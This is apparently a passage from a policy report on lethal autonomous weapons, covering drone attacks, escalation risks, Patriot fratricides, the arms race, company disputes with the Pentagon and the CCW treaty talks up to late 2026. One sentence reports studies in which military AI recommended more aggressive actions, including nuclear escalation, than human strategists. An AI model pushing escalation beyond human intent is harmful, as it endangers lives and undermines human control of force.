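In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which terrorists get hold of tiny drones that hunt individuals. Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, called it science fiction in an IEEE Spectrum op-ed, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he listed the plot's assumptions: governments mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction and cannot keep them from terrorists, no effective defence exists,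 and terrorists can coordinate large attacks. He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

In a later reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) pointed to a recent attack with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria. He predicted that armed groups would launch larger attacks with more autonomy and eventually swarming, but not on a scale that would make drones weapons of mass destruction.

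Events have so far borne him out on armed groups. CNAS's *Countering the Swarm* (2025), by Stacie Pettyjohn and Molly Campbell, describes the attacks that Iranian-backed militias and Yemen's Houthis began in October 2023. On 17 October militias sent two drones at al-Asad, an air base in Iraq. American forces shot one down, but the other, though damaged, got through and injured several soldiers. Two days later a Houthi attack on Israel drew the destroyer USS Carney into a ten-hour battle. Most of the attacks involved only one or two drones or missiles, and American defences stopped most of them. In August 2025 Colombian officials blamed a rebel drone for bringing down a police helicopter and killing more than ten officers.

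This is good evidence that drones spread to armed groups, but weak evidence for the rest of the scenario. Iran supplied the militias and the Houthis, so the groups with the best drones had a state's support. None of these attacks caused anything close to mass destruction, and there is no good public evidence that the drones chose their own targets. Experts who spoke to The Cipher Brief expected true swarms on the battlefield soon, but did not think they were there yet.

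Later findings give less support to Scharre's confidence in defences. Pettyjohn and Campbell found no single system that can defeat all drones, and wrote that repeated attacks had injured troops and depleted American stocks of interceptors. They considered high-power microwaves, which can disable many drones at once, the most promising defence against swarms, but the Pentagon had not yet made them a regular programme. Small Wars Journal's *America Isn’t Ready for a Drone War* (2026) summarises their February 2026 article, in which they still saw gaps in detection, response time and affordable interception, both in the Middle East and at the US border. Defences do adapt, but slowly and at high cost, and a city with no air defences would be much more vulnerable than an American base.

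### Does removing soldiers make war easier to start?

The signatories of the 2015 letter mentioned a second danger, that replacing soldiers with machines reduces the owner's casualties but lowers the threshold for going into battle. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, develops this point. Public support for a war tends to fall as casualties rise, so leaders who expect no deaths among their own troops lose a strong reason to avoid war. Remotely piloted weapons already have this effect, but the need for operators and radio links limits how many an army can use, and autonomy would remove both limits.

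Russell argues that people who want these weapons because they protect soldiers commit the "sole ownership fallacy" of assuming that only their own side will have them. This also partly answers the threshold argument. If both sides have the weapons, each side's machines endanger the other's soldiers, so war still brings casualties. The threshold argument therefore applies best to a strong state attacking a weak one. The United States spent years launching drone strikes in countries where it would probably not have sent large ground forces, which fits the argument, though without drones it might have used cruise missiles or crewed jets.

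Even if drones make force easier to use, the fighting that follows may be less severe. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested this in wargames with players from national-security backgrounds. Teams faced the same crisis, except that the enemy shot down a crewed aircraft in some games and a drone in others. Teams that lost a drone escalated less. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

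The players did not answer to real families or voters, and the drones in the games had remote pilots. We can therefore learn from the results how people react to losing a machine, but little about what happens when a machine fires without a human decision, perhaps at a ship with 200 people aboard. It is quite possible that autonomous weapons would cause more small clashes, most of which leaders would let pass, and a few clashes that they could not ignore.

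### When machines react to machines

Two sides' automated systems could escalate a conflict by responding to each other faster than people can intervene. Scharre calls this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading programs set off one another's sales and wiped about a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes. Most of the value soon came back. Stock exchanges can suspend trading when prices move too violently, but Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is no good way to call a timeout in war. He added that a soldier can follow an ambiguous order, such as to defend himself without starting a war, but doubted that a machine would weigh the consequences the same way.

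Most real experience with autonomous weapons comes from air defence. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery classified a British Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile. Its crew had seconds to decide and received no friendly identification signal from the plane, and approved the launch, which killed both airmen. On 2 April, another Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, this battery was in automatic mode, and when an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, it fired without an order to do so.

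The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software. It also noted that the batteries had faced nine enemy missile attacks amid about 41,000 allied flights. As in the classifier example, even a low error rate matters when real targets are so rare.

Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and destroyed it with a missile. A flash war would begin the same way, with a machine's error followed by an armed response. This incident went no further because both sides belonged to the same coalition and people soon realised what had happened. Two hostile states would find it harder to work out what had happened and would have less reason to believe each other.

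*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame set in a future crisis where autonomous systems were common. Players represented the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and North Korea. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers also warned that machines may miss the signals people send to calm a crisis. But this was a single game, and the organisers and players had to imagine how the weapons would behave, so it illustrates one way escalation could happen but provides almost no evidence of how likely it is.

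According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), studies of military AI have found that it recommends more aggressive actions than human strategists do, including nuclear escalation in simulated conflicts. That is a reason to be careful about AI advisers in a crisis, but proposing a strategy is a very different task from recognising tanks.

### From an arms race to catastrophe

Hendrycks and his co-authors call autonomous weapons an "on-ramp" to catastrophe rather than a catastrophe in themselves. They argue that as automation speeds up combat, people can no longer keep pace, so armies hand more decisions to machines, including decisions about retaliation. A false alarm could then set off a war. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false, when an automatic system might have launched a counterstrike.

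Some researchers argue that competition would stop governments from turning back. In their example, which uses illustrative figures rather than estimates, leaders believe that more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, but that going without it means a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Those leaders might accept the risk of extinction. Each government would prefer everyone to automate less, but none trusts its rivals to hold back.

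The weakest step in the argument is from battlefield weapons to control over nuclear forces. A government can let drones choose their targets while keeping people in charge of nuclear launches. Leaders have some incentive to do so, since a false launch could destroy their own country. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although their statement has no means of verification. The comparison with stock markets is also imperfect, because trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in a second, while drones and missiles take minutes or hours to arrive and eventually run out.

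Catastrophe is still possible. A fast exchange between conventional forces might destroy radars or satellites that a nuclear power needs to detect an attack, and its leaders might then decide under pressure to use nuclear weapons. People would still have to make that decision, even if autonomous weapons had started the crisis. The claim about competition is easier to test, because several governments and companies have already had to choose whether to hold back.

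### Have companies and governments held back?

The signatories of the 2015 letter thought a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead. For some years the race was slower than they had feared. Russell told the Lords in 2023 that most AI researchers were surprised by how slowly armies had introduced autonomous weapons. He attributed this partly to officials' fear of breaking the laws of war. Much of that restraint has since weakened.

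Google is the best-known case. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google chose not to renew its contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, and in March 2026, according to CSIS, it made the Maven Smart System a permanent programme with its own budget line. Google had dropped its promise by then. Hassabis, who had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, and another executive defended the new policy in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Russell called the change "unfortunate" in AFP's *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (2025). The change did not in itself break the 2018 pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, but it removed a broader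 limit.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came under more direct pressure. According to the Arms Control Association, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. It argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons, a narrower objection than the one in the 2018 pledge.

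The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

Hendrycks and his co-authors would expect a company that holds back to lose business to one that does not, and this case partly fits. But OpenAI said its agreement also preserved human responsibility for the use of force, so it is unclear how much the Pentagon gained by switching. The dispute was also about whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its product, which would be an issue even without a foreign rival.

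American spending plans are clearer evidence of competition. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which coordinates the Pentagon's purchases of drones and related software, began in late 2025 with $225 million. CSIS reports a request of roughly $54 billion for the 2027 financial year, about 240 times as much. CSIS supports the expansion and reasons much as the theory predicts. It argues that Russia is already learning from autonomous weapons in combat and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Pettyjohn and Campbell make a similar argument about China, which they say is developing more autonomous drones and buying them in large numbers.

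Not all of this money will pay for weapons that choose their own targets. Congress can cut the request, and much of the case for drones is that they are cheap and keep soldiers away from the front, which is also true of drones with human pilots. When Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo that Vincent obtained two months later gives the command the task of building cheap unmanned forces and "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on each attack or defence than the United States does.

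The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer. It needs new legislation, and the memo told officials to consult Congress about its powers by the end of December 2026. If Congress does not act, the officials wrote, Hegseth can delegate the authority he already has.

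## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

Most governments say they want binding rules on autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the CCW, where every decision needs consensus, so the United States and Russia, which do not want such rules, can block them. Supporters could make a treaty elsewhere, but it would probably not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons.

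### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

A group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013, with Human Rights Watch as coordinator. Some of the founders, including the Nobel peace laureate Jody Williams, had helped win the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, and they reused much of what had worked. They chose a name that newspapers would print, recruited groups in many countries to lobby their own governments, sent people to the diplomatic meetings and looked for small and medium-sized states willing to lead. But the new campaign had no equivalent of the thousands of survivors who could describe what landmines had done to them.

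The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots first asked for a pre-emptive ban on all fully autonomous weapons. It now wants a treaty to ban those that target people or lack meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. The Congressional Research Service's figure is about 30 because it includes only countries that want a pre-emptive ban, and a binding instrument might ban very little.

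Seven months after the Campaign's launch, the CCW's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and most diplomats now accept that some form of human control is necessary. The Campaign deserves part of the credit for both. It has not persuaded the United States, Russia, India or Israel to accept new law, and there is no clear evidence that any government has cancelled a weapon because of it.

### From expert meetings to a draft

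CCW members held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group first met in 2017, and in 2019 it agreed on 11 guiding principles, which affirmed that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for their use. The principles are not binding and do not prohibit any weapon. The group then failed to agree on a report for the 2021 review conference, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*.

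In 2023 CCW members gave the group the more concrete task of writing "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, kept a draft and revised it as delegations commented. By November 2025 more than 40 states, including France, Germany and Italy, had signed a joint paper submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) in support of negotiating from his draft. Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that the number passed 70 during the March 2026 session, when a group of African states joined. In the same week the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

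The group adopted its report that September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report calls for control and human judgment, limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration of use, and a way to deactivate the weapon where feasible. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, records Brazil, Norway and Ireland regretting that the group had dropped language on reliability, predictability and traceability. The group had also dropped language from earlier drafts on legal reviews after a weapon is modified and on human authorisation of important changes to its targets.

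These were some of the most practical parts of the draft, because commanders must be able to predict what a weapon will do and investigators need records of what it did. Austria said that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and would not be a step towards a treaty.

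### The November 2026 conference

The next decision was whether to turn the elements into a protocol. The CCW is a framework treaty with five protocols, each covering a type of weapon or its effects and binding only the states that join it. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞 based on the conference documents, compares the proposals. The seven states in the table are Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The two-year plan appeared in a conference document.

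| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Two-year plan | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided nature | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

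*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and the conference never adopted one. The two-year plan for a new protocol had majority support early in the week, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night, supporters of a treaty then lowered their demand to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

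At about two in the morning, the text on the screen still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". According to reports, Russia objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation had said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had gone.

Løvold favours a treaty, and much of this happened behind closed doors. But the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed part of it to AFP. He said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

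Under the new mandate, the GGE must write, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to LAWS and how states should implement it. The group must also consider whether the law needs further development, and recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. It will meet on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028.

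Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, ABC News reported. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed a "significant step forward", according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

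The new mandate was some progress, since the group's previous task was to list elements and it must now write the instrument itself. The word "elaborate" probably matters less than the campaigners' reaction suggests, because Russia or the United States could have blocked the final text even under a mandate to "negotiate". The lack of a decision on legal force is a bigger problem, because the experts have only 20 days of meetings in two years and will spend some of them arguing about whether the text should be legally binding.

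### What the governments want

The United States argued before the conference that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and repeated that autonomy, used properly, can protect civilians. It prefers a non-binding text because governments could apply it at once, without ratification, and revise it as technology changes. This argument is reasonable for technical guidance, which would quickly become outdated in a treaty, but weaker against a short list of prohibitions. A rule against attacking people without human approval would not need rewriting for each new sensor.

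Russia's position is similar. Its delegate said in September that existing law fully applies, that he saw no convincing case for extra restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. He also wanted the discussion to stay in the CCW, where Russia has a veto.

China appears more favourable to a ban, but its definition of the weapons is very narrow. A 2018 Chinese working paper includes only weapons that are lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout their task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that take them beyond what people expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a Harpy that aborts when a radar goes silent would not be covered. A ban based on this definition would require China to give up almost nothing. In September 2026 China called for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

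India wants more time to discuss the issue and opposes parallel sets of rules in other forums. It says states face different "security realities" and warns against stigmatising new technology. Israel also wants to keep the talks in the CCW, and stresses that the agreed elements do not settle what kind of instrument should follow. The United Kingdom has long held that existing law is sufficient. In 2023 it joined the United States in proposing draft articles that mostly restated that law, and in September 2026 it asked for a new mandate that would preserve consensus.

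The states that want a treaty answer that general principles leave each army to interpret the law for itself. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches", while Mexico and New Zealand argued that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements while writing the rules. Some of these states buy or make advanced weapons. France said it could support a mandate to negotiate but would work towards one everybody could accept, so its support is weaker than Austria's.

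### The two-tier approach

The ICRC, which promotes humanitarian law, has argued since 2021 for a two-tier approach. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and those that target people. It would allow all others only against targets that are military by nature, in places without civilians, within a limited area and time, and under the supervision of someone who can intervene.

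Many governments accept a two-tier approach but disagree about what the first tier should prohibit. For some, it covers only weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, which are already illegal. In September France said the GGE's report confirmed the two-tier approach, while Cuba complained that the report no longer contained it. Both statements make sense if France meant the report's structure and Cuba meant new prohibitions.

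The group never agreed on a ban on weapons that target people. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support, but the final report left it out. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026), a post on its law and policy blog, called on states to return to the ban on weapons that target people. Such a ban would leave Phalanx and Harpy legal and address most of the dignity objection, but it would also rule out a weapon that attacked soldiers more accurately than other soldiers could.

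### Other places to talk

The UN General Assembly adopts resolutions by majority, so no state has a veto, but its resolutions do not bind states. The first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, asked Guterres to collect governments' views. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) presents them. The Assembly's disarmament committee has since approved further resolutions, with 156 states in favour in 2025 and 163 on 29 October 2026. The 2026 resolution called on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states abstained, including China. The vote is good evidence that most states want negotiations, but some of the 163 may not want to join any resulting treaty.

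Regional meetings have helped to build this majority. More than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding instrument in Costa Rica in February 2023, and later conferences in Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Austria brought in more states. The UN Human Rights Council took up new military technologies in 2022. It can consider police and border forces, which the CCW largely leaves out because it is a treaty on armed conflict.

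Another series of meetings deals with military AI more broadly and produces only voluntary commitments. The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits, on responsible AI in the military domain, in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, though China did not. At the next summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the result, and neither the United States nor China did. More than 50 countries have endorsed the American Political Declaration of 2023, which recommends testing, senior review and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but does not ban anything.

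### What earlier bans achieved

The CCW has not banned a new category of weapon since blinding lasers in 1995. It has made new law since then, despite press reports that it has made none in 30 years. In 2003 its members adopted Protocol V, which requires the parties to a conflict to record the explosives they use and help clear what remains afterwards, but does not ban any weapon.

The laser ban is the most encouraging precedent, because states agreed on it before any army had used the weapon widely. It has 111 parties, including the United States, Russia and China. However, it covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies gave up little and kept the lasers they use to measure distance and guide bombs. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful for many kinds of weapon, and some autonomous weapons are already in service.

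In 1996, the CCW agreed only on limited restrictions on landmines. Canada then led negotiations outside the CCW, and about 14 months later 122 states signed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia, China and India did not join, yet the legal trade in these mines almost stopped, and several governments outside the treaty used fewer of them. A similar process led by Norway produced a treaty in 2008 on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. That treaty exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten of these bombs if each can detect and attack a single target. Its negotiators thus treated a machine's ability to find its own target as a way to protect civilians.

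Both treaties have weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which had joined the cluster munitions treaty, used cluster munitions against each other, and Lithuania left that treaty in March 2025. Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland also decided in 2025 to leave the landmine treaty, and their withdrawals have taken effect. About 160 states remain in it, but the five that left all border Russia or its ally Belarus, which suggests that governments will keep a promise to give up a weapon only while they feel fairly safe without it.

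### How would anyone check?

Limits on autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missiles or mines, because autonomy may depend on a software setting, as with the Altius drone, rather than on something an inspector can count or find in a warehouse. Even if an army let inspectors read its code, it could install a different version the next day. It would also have good reason to keep the code secret, since an enemy who knew how the software recognised targets could learn to deceive it. In September, Turkey put on record that nothing in the GGE's report should require states to share source code or training data.

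Some partial checks would avoid this problem. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record the video, sensor data and human commands for each attack, then deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the file with an international body. The fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, does not reveal its contents. If someone later alleged that a machine had chosen the target, inspectors could ask for the recording and compute the code again. A mismatch would show that somebody had altered the file. This method could not show that a commander had thought carefully before approving the target, or reveal an attack the army never registered.

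The United States has suggested that states voluntarily share how they apply the law to these weapons, which would build some confidence but catch few states that cheat. A treaty could also limit things that outsiders can see, such as the production of very small armed drones. Such a limit would address Stuart Russell's fear of mass attacks better than a rule about software, though factories that make civilian drones could quickly switch to armed ones.

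Arms treaties do not always need a way to verify compliance. The protocol on blinding laser weapons has no inspection system, and the landmine treaty relies mainly on annual reports and evidence from the field. But cheating on a ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to prove, because the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person or software chose the target, whereas a mine that injures someone is easy to identify as a banned weapon. Cheating would also be more useful in battle.

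### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters have a way to start negotiations without consensus. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority agrees, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts that majority at 65 and counts 66 CCW members that have said they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. That is only one more than needed, and some of those governments might not support a conference that the United States opposed. Article 8 also says the conference may agree on a protocol "with the full participation of all States represented", which an opponent could interpret as another requirement for consensus.

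The alternative is to leave the CCW, as Canada and Norway did. Singapore objected in September that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons. 日本時事新聞 makes the same point about Japan, arguing that if China, Russia, North Korea and the United States stayed out, a treaty would restrict Japan but not the armies around it. South Africa wants binding negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW, because competing forums would deepen divisions.

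These objections are strong if the purpose is to stop an arms race between the major powers, but weaker if it is to limit the spread of the weapons, since most countries would buy them rather than develop them. A treaty that banned transfers could shrink the market, and its members could refuse to host or help allies that used the weapons. If Russia did not take part, negotiators could also write stricter rules, including the ban on weapons that target people. The drawback is that the most capable armies would remain free to use the weapons and might take less interest in the CCW talks.
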